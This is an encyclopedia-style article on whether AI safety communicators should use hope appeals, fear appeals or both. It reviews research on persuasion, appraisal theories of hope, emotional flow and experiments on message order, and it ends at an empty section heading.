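# Hope appeals and positive visions of the future in AI safety communication

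## Hope, fear and the debate over how to talk about AI risk

AI safety communication means telling the public, journalists and politicians about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and what could reduce them. Communicators who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have to decide what their audience should feel. They can describe the danger and leave people frightened, describe a good future and a way to reach it, or do both in the same message. Activists, researchers and company leaders disagree about which of these works. Much of the disagreement rests on psychological claims that researchers can test.

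An AI catastrophe is harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The magazine Undark reported that many of the people who build AI signed it. People who warn of such a catastrophe usually describe two ways it could happen: someone misuses AI, for example to engineer a pandemic, or an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they lose control of it.

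### Two positions, and some people who hold both

One argument for hope is that people tend to disengage from bad news they feel unable to change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on mobilising the public, attributes the weak response to extinction warnings partly to people's habit of avoiding reminders of death. A biomedicine graduate, commenting on a post by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that ordinary people look at a light post about AI risk, then give up once they see no way to influence anything. On this view, an audience needs something to work toward. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, tell fellow researchers that nobody can create a good future without a picture of it, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that fear is not enough. The bloggers Rudolf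 and Florence write that the AI safety field's visions of what AI could do for people have shrunk as powerful AI has come closer, partly because those who expect extinction concentrate on avoiding it.

The opposing case is that people are already too comfortable, and that hope makes them relax. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, lists reasons why people can grasp the risk intellectually and still "not feel it". They assume that clever people in charge will sort things out. Every earlier prophecy of the end of the world has failed, and films have taught them that the hero wins. Humans also instinctively fear heights, large animals and sudden noises, but not computer programs. A cheerful message gives such people the reassurance they already wanted. In *Thinking about the future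 of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026), who is upbeat by temperament, describes feeling drawn to the belief that AI will make the world strange and new without endangering it, and suspects that someone with the same impulse would have played down both World Wars before they began. This is one writer's introspection, and researchers have tested the worry about complacency mostly on climate change.

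Neither argument is conclusive. If people avoid thinking about death, hope is only one possible remedy, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends a different one, talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. And if people fail to feel a danger, hope may not be the reason.

Several prominent speakers express both hope and fear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that he was both an optimist and "deeply afraid". *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) uses technological optimism to mean expecting AI to become extremely powerful, perhaps soon. This is a forecast about capability and can itself be a reason for fear. Clark is also hopeful that people can make these systems work for them, though he says success is not certain. People in this debate often confuse these two meanings of "optimism". Even Soares and his co-author Eliezer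 Yudkowsky, who are among the most pessimistic people in the field, express hope. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on their book's website, they write that humanity can still halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and that a future without an AI disaster would probably be wonderful, but they insist that people face the danger first.

Others think communicators shouldn't start by choosing an emotion. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that speakers should say what they actually believe, because listeners notice when someone talks about job losses or chatbot-assisted terrorism while privately worrying about extinction. He recalls dinners where guests cautiously raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that self-improving AI was the more urgent fear and could arrive within three years. Politicians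 who attend dinners with AI campaigners don't represent the electorate, so the anecdote is weak evidence about the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, took a related position in July 2026. When a Semafor columnist asked whether optimism might be a better sales pitch, he said that the group's latest report aimed at careful analysis and that others could make it inspiring.

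Speaking plainly about AI risk does not settle what tone to use, though, and a frightening message may frighten nobody if it sounds casual or dry. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) discusses two recent warnings by AI safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a tone Wennerberg thought suited a fun fact. Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI going out of control would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally, but Wennerberg found this warning buried under dry qualifiers.

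Other critics reject both the hopeful and the frightening stories about AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that blind belief in talk of extinction hides economic and social upheaval. By their reasoning, a hopeful message about avoiding extinction distracts from these problems just as a frightening one does.

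### Fear appeals, hope appeals and efficacy

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat, usually along with a way to avert it. One example is "Companies are building machines they cannot control, and those machines could kill your children. Ask your senator to vote for a ban." A hope appeal tries to persuade people by showing them what to do and making them feel hope, the emotion that arises when a wanted outcome seems possible but not certain. An example is "Independent testing helped make flying safe, and it can help make AI safe enough to cure diseases. Ask your senator to fund it." Worthington's *Hope Appeals*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, makes the specific action part of the definition, so a company video about future cures that asks nothing of its viewers is not a hope appeal, even if it leaves them hopeful.

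Both kinds of message depend on efficacy, the belief that action can succeed. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, for example that testing AI systems before release would catch the dangerous ones. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out the action, such as writing to a senator or speaking at a meeting. Collective efficacy is the belief that people together can do it, for instance that enough voters will write for a law to pass. Response efficacy and self-efficacy can do much to help a smoker quit, but nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe by changing a personal habit, so collective efficacy ought to matter much more here than in most health campaigns.

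The standard account of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. A reader first judges how bad and how likely a threat is. If it seems minor, the reader loses interest. If it seems serious, the reader becomes frightened and judges efficacy, meaning whether some action would work and whether they could manage it. Readers who think they can act effectively deal with the danger, while the others deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the messenger is a crank. The model partly eases the argument between the two camps, because people who turn away from warnings about AI may be missing a credible course of action, which a writer can supply without being cheerful. PauseAI does this on a page that explains at length why people freeze, then ends by telling readers to write a letter,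 join a protest, give money or join the group.

### How to read the studies

The best evidence on these questions comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly assigned groups different messages and compare their answers. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, ran one on AI risk with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different version of an article about catastrophic AI risk (frightening, hopeful or mixed), and a control group read none of them. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards is evidence that the articles caused it.

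A before-and-after survey provides much weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard book talk viewed existential risk from AI before and after the talk. Because there was no control group, any shift could come from the talk, from answering the same questions twice, or from a wish to please the hosts. The audience had also chosen to attend, so its views may not be typical of the public.

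Respondents usually answer on a seven-point scale, and the wording of the two ends affects what their answers can show. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured whether people see AI as an opportunity or a risk to society, from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and separately measured how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Someone who expects both enormous benefits and enormous danger has to choose the middle of the first scale, as do people with no opinion. This is awkward for research on hope because Clark and Soares both hold roughly that combination of views.

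Researchers often report results as a coefficient, written *b*, which is the number of points the answer changes when the thing under study changes by one unit. If the control group averages 4.5 on support for regulation and the group that read a hopeful article averages 4.9, then *b* = 0.4 for the article. That is the same shift as if 40 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. For a feeling such as hope, measured on its own seven-point scale, *b* = 0.4 means that people who reported one point more hope gave answers 0.4 points higher on average. Standardised coefficients, often written β, are in standard deviations, so readers cannot compare them directly with *b*.

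By convention, a difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the message had no effect. Whether a gap meets that standard depends heavily on the number of people. With 300 in each group and a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the standard error of the gap between two groups is 1.6 × √(2/300), or about 0.13, so the gap must reach roughly 0.26 points to be significant. If hope really beat fear by 0.1, a study of that size would usually miss it, so "no significant difference" does not mean "equally effective". Testing many things can cause the opposite error, because twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist will produce one significant result on average. Johanna admits to having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to be cautious.

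A mediator is a feeling or belief through which a message has its effect. To estimate how much of the effect comes through a feeling, researchers commonly measure how much the message raises the feeling and how much people's answers differ with each extra point of it, among those who read the same message, then multiply the two. If a frightening article raises fear by 1 point, and each extra point of fear goes with 0.3 points more support for a pause in AI development, then 0.3 points of the article's effect on support appear to come through fear.

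Random assignment supports only the first step, because it determined who read the article but not who felt afraid. A person who already distrusted AI companies may feel more fear on reading and also want a pause, so distrust could account for much of the 0.3. People may also report a feeling that fits the opinion they are about to give. Ordinary surveys have this problem at every step. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that people who fear uncontrollable AI also worry more about misinformation and insufficient regulation, but this cannot show that frightening someone would change their view of regulation. As a commenter pointed out to Johanna, the experiment also used only one article per emotion, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the result.

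### What hope might change

When people ask whether hope "works", they may have any of these outcomes in mind:

- Perceived risk: how likely or how severe people think an AI catastrophe is.
- Support for regulation. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.
- Support for a pause, which is a more drastic request. The same survey asked about a six-month moratorium on certain AI development.
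- Seeking information, including conversations with friends about the subject.
- Taking part in politics: writing to a representative, protesting, donating, or voting on the issue. Surveys mostly record what people intend to do, and Worthington cautions that people do not always follow through.

Hope that regulators can manage the dangers of AI could make a person more supportive of regulation but less worried, and a less worried person may see no reason to stop development. In Johanna's results, people who felt more hope while reading were more likely to say they would look up the risks and talk about them, but less likely to support a pause. People who felt more fear were more likely to do all three. The finding on hope could therefore lead a group that needs volunteers to appeal to hope and a group that wants a moratorium to avoid it.

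## How a message makes people feel hope

The same message can leave one reader hopeful and another unmoved. Many psychologists explain this through appraisals, people's judgements of what a situation means for their goals. Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, describes experiments that showed volunteers distressing films, including a safety film for woodworkers in which a man loses a finger. Some volunteers first heard a recording that said no one was really hurt, or one that encouraged them to watch with detachment. They reported less distress than a comparison group and had lower heart rates and skin conductance. A recording that stressed the threat had the opposite effect. Since everyone saw the same scenes, the difference came from how people judged them.

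Lazarus links each emotion to a typical judgement. Anxiety comes from facing an uncertain threat to one's existence, relief from a bad situation improving or going away, and hope from "fearing the worst but wanting better". On this account, hope is only partly pleasant, so a message about AI that leaves out all danger may make readers cheerful but not hopeful.

Hope and fear also begin with similar judgements. Underhill (2012), in *Examining the Effects of Hope and Fear Appeals on Cognitive Processing*, reviews earlier research and concludes that people feel either emotion when something matters to them, its outcome is uncertain and they have little control over it. They feel fear when events seem to be moving away from what they want, and hope when events seem to be moving towards it. For example, two people may read that a company plans to train a more powerful AI system and agree that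 the stakes are high. One feels hopeful because she thinks regulators are catching up, while the other is frightened because he thinks they are falling behind.

### Hope without optimism

Bury (2017), in *The Psychology of Hope*, distinguishes hope from optimism, though people often use the words as synonyms. Optimism is the expectation that things will go well, so it grows as success becomes more likely. Hope requires only that a good outcome be possible and that the person care a lot about it. Fans of a last-place team can hope their team beats the leaders without expecting it to.

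In Bury's studies, optimism rose in a straight line with the perceived chance of success. Among people with a strong stake in the outcome, hope followed a cubic curve, rising steeply while the chance was still low, flattening out, then climbing again alongside optimism. When participants had to choose between the two words, they tended to pick hope at low odds and optimism at high odds.

Pessimists can therefore be hopeful. *Communicating Hope about Societal Issues*, a 2019 dissertation on climate change, identified a group of people who stayed hopeful even though they strongly doubted that humanity would succeed. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly warn of extinction from AI but insist that humanity can still halt the race.

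Hope differs from a wish because people can wish for impossible things, such as a different past. It also differs from efficacy, which is a belief about what an action can achieve. Hope is a feeling and doesn't require action. A patient's family can hope that an operation goes well while knowing they can do nothing to help the surgeon. Efficacy can still contribute to hope. *Hope in the Depths of Despair* reports a vaccination experiment in which the part of a fear appeal that explained how to avoid the danger made readers hopeful.

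The psychologist C. R. Snyder saw a much closer connection between hope and action. *Hope and mental health* (Schafer, 2024) lists the three parts of hope in his theory: a goal, "pathways" (the routes to it that a person can think of) and "agency" (the motivation to follow them). In this theory, hope is a way of thinking, and emotions follow from it. Snyder calls people high in hope if they can see several routes and feel able to use them, and such people will judge success fairly likely. Bury objects that this makes hope hard to distinguish from optimism or self-efficacy. The theory also leaves out the hopes people place in others, such as surgeons, football teams or governments. *Where There is Hope There is Meaning*, an essay published by the existential psychology society ISSEP, gives the example of a prisoner who has no path to freedom and hopes anyway.

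This disagreement matters for AI because few citizens can see how anything they do would make AI systems safer. If Snyder is right, they will have little hope until someone shows them a way. If Lazarus and Bury are right, they may already hope that engineers or governments will solve the problem, and that hope may still motivate them to act. Bury argues that hope usually motivates action where action is possible, and found that among people with a strong stake in a goal, those who hoped more when the odds were low also put more effort into it. Bury also acknowledges that hope may merely comfort people. Researchers on climate communication share this worry, and they single out constructive hope, which rests on believing that people can and will act.

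### Persuasive hope theory

Amy Chadwick, a communication researcher at Ohio University, drew on appraisal research to explain how messages produce hope, and called the result persuasive hope theory. In Worthington's account, readers first make four judgements about the outcome a message offers. Chadwick wrote a passage about climate change to encourage each of them:

- Importance: does this outcome matter to me? The passage told students that the climate affects their well-being in many ways.
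- Goal congruence: does it fit what I already want? Chadwick had found that undergraduates cared about saving money, so the passage promised savings of at least $500 a year from using less energy and hot water and making less trash.
- Future expectation: would it make the future better? Students read about cleaner air, mild summers and longer lives.
- Possibility: could it happen? The passage called success very likely, because billions of people were already taking action.

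Readers then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. A writer can help by describing a case where the action succeeded, or by showing people like the reader managing it. According to the theory, a reader who answers no to any of these questions will not feel hope.

Whether a message makes people feel hope depends heavily on the audience. Worthington gives the example of a message asking people in Utqiaġvik, in northern Alaska, to turn off unneeded lights so they can see the night sky. It appeals to respect for nature, one of the community's traditional values. Someone elsewhere in the United States could believe the message and feel no hope, because the Utqiaġvik sky has little to do with their own goals. Similarly, a promise that safe AI will speed up drug discovery may give little hope to a reader whose main worry is keeping a job.

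The theory covers response efficacy and self-efficacy but not collective efficacy, which is a gap for AI. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Communicating hope about societal issues*, which draws its advice from the 2019 dissertation, recommends strengthening all three and suggests giving reasons to think that people will try. A campaign to regulate AI companies needs both collective efficacy and reasons to think that people will try, since one person's letter achieves little unless many others write too.

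Evidence for the theory is limited. In an early experiment, which Underhill describes, Chadwick gave undergraduates strong or weak versions of hopeful messages about climate change or seasonal flu. Only the climate message raised all four appraisals. Together the appraisals accounted for 14% of the variation in how hopeful students felt about climate change, and the rest came from other causes or imprecise measurement. Average hope stayed below the midpoint of a five-point scale for both topics. Underhill suspects that the students didn't see either topic as their own problem.

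Chadwick's 2015 experiment independently varied whether a climate message's passages on importance, goal congruence, future expectation and possibility were strong or weak, which gave 16 versions. Each of 245 undergraduates read one version and answered questions before and after reading.

The design can test each ingredient fairly efficiently, because about half of all the students saw its strong version and half saw its weak one. A difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, ignoring the extra precision from the questions asked beforehand. But the theory also claims that a message won't produce hope if any one ingredient is missing. Testing that claim requires comparing individual versions of the message, each read by about 15 students, and a difference would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation to be significant. The experiment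 was therefore much better suited to showing that an ingredient adds hope than to showing that hope requires it.

Chadwick expected hope to increase people's attention, interest and intention to act, and to make them judge the message more effective. Worthington reports some support for these effects but says they need more research. The theory also allows a message to change intentions directly, without making anyone hopeful, so if readers of a hopeful message become more willing to act, hope may not be the reason.

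### Why certainty removes hope

Chadwick's four appraisals set no upper limit on likelihood. In her climate passage, she described success as very likely, and her theory doesn't explain what happens when readers think it is guaranteed. *Re-visiting hope as a discrete emotion and its role in Persuasion* (2023), by Shen, Li and colleagues at Penn State, adds this limit by defining hope as an emotion about a goal that a person has not yet reached and whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

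At a probability of 1, people expect the outcome and can wait for it. At 0, nothing anyone does could bring it about. People may still long for it, and those who cannot stop wanting it may despair. Going from no chance to a slight one can matter a great deal because it makes hope possible, which fits the steep early rise that Bury found.

According to the Penn State researchers, a message can produce hope by pointing out the gap between the present and the goal, then offering a good but uncertain prospect of closing it. In an online experiment about sugary drinks, they found that hope had an effect beyond that of fear, both on cutting down consumption and on support for related public policies. They also found that hope and fear may strengthen or weaken each other's effects. The policy result is more relevant to AI, where most people can do little except support or oppose what governments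 propose.

The researchers' notes give a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which seems to measure how hopeful people felt, not how persuaded they were. Participants reported surprisingly high hope before reading anything. Shen and colleagues suspected that people were yearning for something positive during the Covid-19 pandemic.

*Hope Appeals Meta-Analysis* (Ledford, 2020), a master's thesis that combined 15 studies, found no significant overall effect of hope appeals on persuasion. Hope appeals did have a positive effect compared with unemotional messages, and they increased information seeking. The increase in information seeking agrees with Johanna's finding that people who felt more hope while reading about AI risk were more likely to say they would look the subject up.

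### Fewer objections, and the problem of accuracy

Underhill's own experiment examined what readers think while they read. Its 621 participants were students, and its topic was money because earlier interviews and a survey had shown that students cared about their finances after graduation. One group read that they could overcome a bad economy and become financially secure, another that they probably could not, and a third read an unemotional explanation of credit scores. Everyone then received four pieces of financial advice. Some students got sensible advice, such as packing a lunch and tracking spending, while others got poor advice, such as neglecting school to earn as much as possible. Underhill attributed the advice to either a professional financial adviser or a second-year communication student, for 12 groups in total (3 × 2 × 2).

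The students wrote down their thoughts about the message and later about the advice, and assistants sorted these into supportive thoughts, counterarguments and neutral remarks. Readers of the frightening message wrote an average of 0.88 counterarguments, compared with 0.32 for the hopeful message and 0.18 for the explanation of credit scores. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Underhill also writes in the abstract that the hopeful message produced more supportive thoughts than the frightening one, but the difference (2.28 versus 2.02) was not statistically significant.

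People tend to argue with unwelcome news. Underhill describes a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which students read that caffeine raises women's risk of breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were more likely to doubt the article, while men's doubts did not depend on how much they consumed. In Underhill's first pilot survey, students had already rated their confidence in reaching financial security at 5.37 out of 7. The hopeful message agreed with that belief and the frightening one contradicted it, so the hopeful message may have met fewer objections. If PauseAI is right that most people assume clever people will sort AI out, a hopeful message about AI would meet little resistance for the same reason.

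Whichever message they had read, students wrote about twice as many supportive thoughts about sensible advice as about poor advice, so hope did not make them uncritical of everything. Readers of the hopeful message also recognised slightly more of what they had read about the advice and its source (4.18 items out of 5, against 3.83 for the frightening message). Readers of the frightening message wrote more supportive thoughts about the advice (1.41 against 1.13), perhaps because they were looking for a solution. The experiment showed little about trust in the messenger, since students judged the adviser and the communication student mainly by the quality of the advice attributed to them.

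If readers examine a hopeful claim less closely than a frightening one, they may raise fewer counterarguments, but they are also less likely to notice when the claim is false. *Expanding the Theory of Persuasive Hope* (Lillie, Scherr and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in an experiment with 744 women who were planning or considering pregnancy. All of them read information about a prenatal genetic test, and some versions included a hopeful story. The story made women more hopeful, which made them more willing to take the test. Hope also reduced their ethical concerns about testing, although the message never discussed ethics.

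A hopeful message about AI curing diseases could similarly reduce worries about surveillance or unemployment without mentioning either, though that experiment didn't concern AI. Writers who use hope therefore have to check their claims more strictly, because their readers may not check them. Chadwick's passages about a beautiful future and billions of people taking action were useful for testing a theory, but a campaign that printed them would make promises it couldn't support.

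### A four-sentence example

The table takes a short, invented message to American voters and shows what each sentence should make the reader believe.

| Sentence | Appraisal |
|---|---|
| "Keeping people in charge of advanced AI would protect your family and your say in how the country is run." | Importance and goal congruence |
| "With AI we can trust, doctors could treat diseases that are incurable today." | Future expectation |
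| "Nobody can promise we will get there, but safety laws helped make cars far safer than they were in the 1960s, and laws can make AI safer too." | Possibility |
| "Write to your senator this week and ask for independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems." | Efficacy |

A reader who thinks disaster is certain may agree that human control matters and that cures would be wonderful, but the message fails because they don't believe a good outcome is possible. They could fairly object that regulators learned from car crashes one at a time, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Unless the writer answers this convincingly, the cures will seem out of reach and writing to a senator will seem pointless. The writer doesn't have to show that success is likely, though. According to Bury's findings, a person who cares a lot about the outcome can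 become hopeful even when the chance of it is small.

The message fails at the same sentence for a reader who thinks success is certain, but for the opposite reason. All four of Chadwick's appraisals are favourable, but this reader doesn't see the outcome as uncertain in the Penn State researchers' sense. Only the words "Nobody can promise we will get there" challenge the reader's confidence, and they are unlikely to be enough. The reader finishes the message pleased and sees no need to write to anyone. The reader would have to take the danger seriously before the rest of the message could produce hope.

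## Putting hope after fear in the same message

The simplest way to make a confident reader take the danger seriously is to describe it first. A writer could open the four-sentence message with "Companies are building machines they cannot control", then go on to human control, new cures, safer cars and the letter to a senator. Communication researchers call the change in a reader's feelings over the course of a message "emotional flow". This approach would appeal to people who warn about AI because fear and hope would no longer compete. But a message can benefit from containing both emotions even if their order makes no difference, and few experiments have tested the order itself.

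### Emotional flow

Robin Nabi, a communication researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, set out the idea in *Emotional Flow in Persuasive Health Messages* (2015). Persuasion research had mostly studied one emotion at a time, usually fear. Some newer work looked at mixtures of emotions, but it tended to add up what people had felt by the end, so a message that went from fear to hope could score the same as one that went from hope to fear. Nabi argued that researchers should track how feelings change within a message and from one message to the next in a campaign.

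Nabi and Melanie Green applied the idea to stories in *The Role of a Narrative's Emotional Flow in Promoting Persuasive Outcomes* (2015). They define an emotional shift broadly, as a move between negative and positive feelings in either direction, a move between similar feelings (such as fear to anger), or a change in the strength of one feeling, such as unease growing into fright. A message that only gets scarier therefore has emotional flow too, so evidence that emotional flow works is not necessarily evidence for ending on hope.

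Shifts between emotions can hold an audience's attention, and suspense is the clearest case. *Persuasive Effects of Emotional Flow in Narratives* (Alam, 2018) gives the example of a hero in danger. The audience is afraid, then hopeful when a friend learns of the problem, then afraid again when the friend is delayed, and it keeps watching to find out what happens. Nabi and Green add that people often pick a story because they want their mood to change. Unexpected turns also cause surprise and interest, which may lead people to look up the subject afterwards, and strong feelings give them a reason to talk about it.

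Hope might also feel more intense after fear for a physical reason. According to the psychologist Dolf Zillmann's excitation transfer theory, bodily arousal takes time to fade, so arousal left over from one emotion can make the next one stronger. Someone's heart may still be beating fast from the frightening part of a message when the hopeful part begins.

The case for ending on hope is that different emotions lead people to do different things. *Go with the flow* (Noland, 2025) summarises Nabi's suggested sequence for health messages, which uses humour to win attention, then sadness to make people think harder, then hope to motivate them to act. Sadness makes a poor ending because it can lead people to withdraw. *Hope and Fear in an Advertisement Context* found that fear narrows the range of thoughts and actions people consider, while hope broadens it. In those advertisements, plans for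 personal or social action were among the things that replaced fear with hope. Alam also describes a study of binge-drinking messages in which people felt less discomfort and were less defensive after a message that moved from negative to positive than after one that stayed negative. Bury acknowledges, however, that hope may merely comfort people.

### Fear appeals that already contain hope

Many fear appeals already follow this order, presenting a threat and then advice on how to avoid it. The threat produces fear, and the advice probably produces hope. Nabi and Myrick (2019) argue in *Uplifting Fear Appeals* that researchers have overlooked this hope.

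Some of the effect attributed to fear may come from hope. PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) reports a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals do change attitudes and behaviour. Many people cite this kind of evidence in favour of frightening the public, but it cannot show whether the frightening half of a message or the reassuring half caused the change.

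Nabi and Myrick looked for an effect of hope in two existing sets of data on sun-safety messages. In both, the link between hope and people's intentions depended on self-efficacy, meaning how capable they felt of protecting themselves. Hope also predicted intentions on its own, though less consistently. These results held after the researchers controlled for the four beliefs that usually explain why fear appeals work: severity, likelihood, response efficacy and self-efficacy. Hope therefore seems to be distinct from efficacy. But the researchers didn't assign people to feel hopeful, and cheerful people may both feel more hope and report stronger intentions.

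*Hope in the Depths of Despair* followed the sequence more closely in an online experiment by University of Georgia researchers on vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause genital warts. Participants read about the infection, then about how well the vaccine works. Believing in the vaccine raised people's hope more when they saw a greater threat. Hope in turn predicted people's intention to protect themselves and accounted for part of the link between efficacy and intention.

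To illustrate this pattern with invented numbers, suppose an extra point of perceived efficacy adds 0.2 points of hope among people who see little threat and 0.5 points among people who see a serious one, and each point of hope adds 0.4 points of intention. Through hope, the extra point of efficacy then raises intention by 0.08 points (0.2 × 0.4) for the unworried reader and 0.20 points (0.5 × 0.4) for the worried one. This pattern is the best reason in the literature for telling a complacent reader about the danger before offering a solution.

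The Georgia experiment doesn't show whether order matters, because everyone in it read about the threat before the vaccine. Perceived threat might strengthen the effect of efficacy information just as much if people read about the threat second.

### What a test of order needs

To credit the order, researchers need five groups:

- fear only
- hope only
- fear, then hope
- hope, then fear
- a control group that gets an unrelated message or none

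Comparing "fear, then hope" with fear alone shows whether adding hope helps, and comparing it with hope alone shows whether the fear was necessary. Only the comparison with "hope, then fear" isolates the effect of order, because both groups see the same material. The control group shows whether any of the messages had an effect.

A message that combines fear and hope also usually takes twice as long to read as either part alone, so if it does better, the extra material may be the reason. Researchers can deal with this by lengthening the fear-only and hope-only versions or adding neutral filler to them.

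The study also has to be large, because two orderings of the same material will probably differ only slightly in their effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 390 people in each, or nearly 2,000 across all five groups.

### Experiments on order and endings

The most complete design comes from environmental communication. *Awesome, Awful* (2024) describes an experiment in which 979 American adults watched videos. Some saw clips from nature programmes about coral reefs or forests that showed only natural beauty, and some saw clips that showed only the damage people have done. Others saw both, in one order or the other. A control group watched an unrelated video, such as one about dollar bills.

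The researchers expected that one part might sharpen the feelings produced by the other, so that a dying reef would seem sadder after a healthy one. They found no contrast effect for awe, hope, sadness or fear. The mixed videos did produce more poignancy, the bittersweet feeling people have at a graduation, and people who felt more of it were more willing to share the video. But the mixed videos did not make people more willing to share or more supportive of environmental policies than the single-tone videos did.

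In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, three of the researchers add that every environmental video raised policy support compared with the control. They suspect that some viewers found the mixed videos manipulative. With about 196 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1. It also tested beauty rather than hope. A healthy reef shows people what they stand to lose but gives them no reason to think they can save it.

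In Alam's experiment, 347 students read a story about Justin, who drinks vodka mixed with Red Bull. In one version he has a good night out, in another he has a cardiac arrest, and two longer versions include both events in opposite orders. Readers of the two-part stories were more absorbed than readers of the one-part stories (4.52 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and identified more with Justin (3.94 against 3.39), but they were no more likely to look up information about the drink or share the story. Absorption was nearly the same whether the two-part story ended badly (4.56) or well (4.45).

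The two-part stories were more than 400 words long and the others little over 200, so length could explain why the two-part stories were more absorbing. A health campaign would also be unlikely to use the happy ending, in which Justin simply remembers how much fun the evening had been before he collapsed.

Other researchers have kept the order fixed and changed only the ending. In 2020, a team reported three experiments on climate messages with American participants. In the first, 200 people read a text with an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. Those who read the pessimistic ending rated the risk from global warming slightly higher (5.66 against 5.20 on a scale from 0 to 7), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The team then showed 449 people a video in which only the last six seconds differed, followed by the written endings. The pessimistic version again led to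 higher ratings (5.56 against 5.17), and this difference was statistically significant.

The third experiment is the most relevant to hope because it measured efficacy. Hope is supposed to help people feel that they can act. A nationally representative sample of 1,115 people saw an optimistic ending, a pessimistic one that still allowed for turning things around, or a fatalistic one that suggested it was too late. They then rated how strongly they agreed that their own actions influence climate change. The three groups did not differ significantly.

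The team went further and concluded that pessimistic endings strengthen people's belief that their actions matter. They argue that gloomier endings felt more intense, and that people who found the message more intense believed more strongly in their own influence. Multiplying the two links gives an indirect effect of about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. But the groups' average beliefs were practically the same, so either something else about the gloomy endings cancelled this gain or there was no gain. People who already feel responsible for the climate may simply find such messages more intense.

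Noland tested Nabi's three-emotion sequence with a real public service film about skin cancer, *Dear 16-Year-Old Me*. The film opens with jokes, moves on to symptoms and bereavement, and ends with prevention and treatment. Students saw the first two parts alone, with the hopeful ending, or with neutral information about causes instead. Those who saw the hopeful ending were more emotionally aroused (5.41 on a nine-point scale, against 4.06 with no third part and 3.88 with the neutral one). They also felt more pleasure than those who saw no third part.

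Higher arousal was associated with lower perceived risk of skin cancer and less willingness to like, share or comment on the film. Noland suggests that the intensity distracted people from the content. Only 52 students took part, so this is weak evidence for advice in either direction. With about 17 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation.

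*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (February 2026) was a larger study, in which University of Connecticut researchers gave 440 students facts about HPV, facts followed by a threat, or facts followed by a threat and then hope. The three versions produced no significant differences in how students felt overall, or in whether unvaccinated students intended to get the vaccine. Unvaccinated students did react more emotionally to the hopeful version than vaccinated students did. Students' views of vaccines were the best predictor of intention, and their emotional response was the weakest of the four significant predictors.

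*Emotional shifts in health messages as a strategy for generating talk* (Peinado and Nabi, 2024) compared messages that changed tone with messages that did not. According to the Connecticut researchers, people who read messages that moved from negative to positive felt more capable, had stronger intentions to protect themselves and talked more about the subject than people who read consistently frightening ones. But Noland reports that shifts in both directions increased emotional intensity and depth of thought, and Alam reports that Peinado's earlier work found no significant overall difference between positive and negative endings. The change in tone may have mattered more than its direction.

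| Study | Bad news only | Good news only | Bad, then good | Good, then bad | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hope in the Depths of Despair* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Climate endings, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Awesome, Awful* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noland | Yes, after humour | No | Yes, after humour | No | No |
| *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* | Yes | No | Yes | No | Facts only |

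The two experiments that compared both orders found little sign that order mattered, and neither used a hopeful message like one a campaigner would write. The closest meta-analysis, *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, pools research with 5,772 participants on messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. Messages about benefits raised positive emotions by 0.31 standard deviations, and messages about drawbacks raised negative ones by 0.22. If a whole message changes feelings by that much, reordering its parts will probably change them less. Apart from the mixed article in Johanna's experiment, all this evidence concerns health or the environment.

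### The AI Doc

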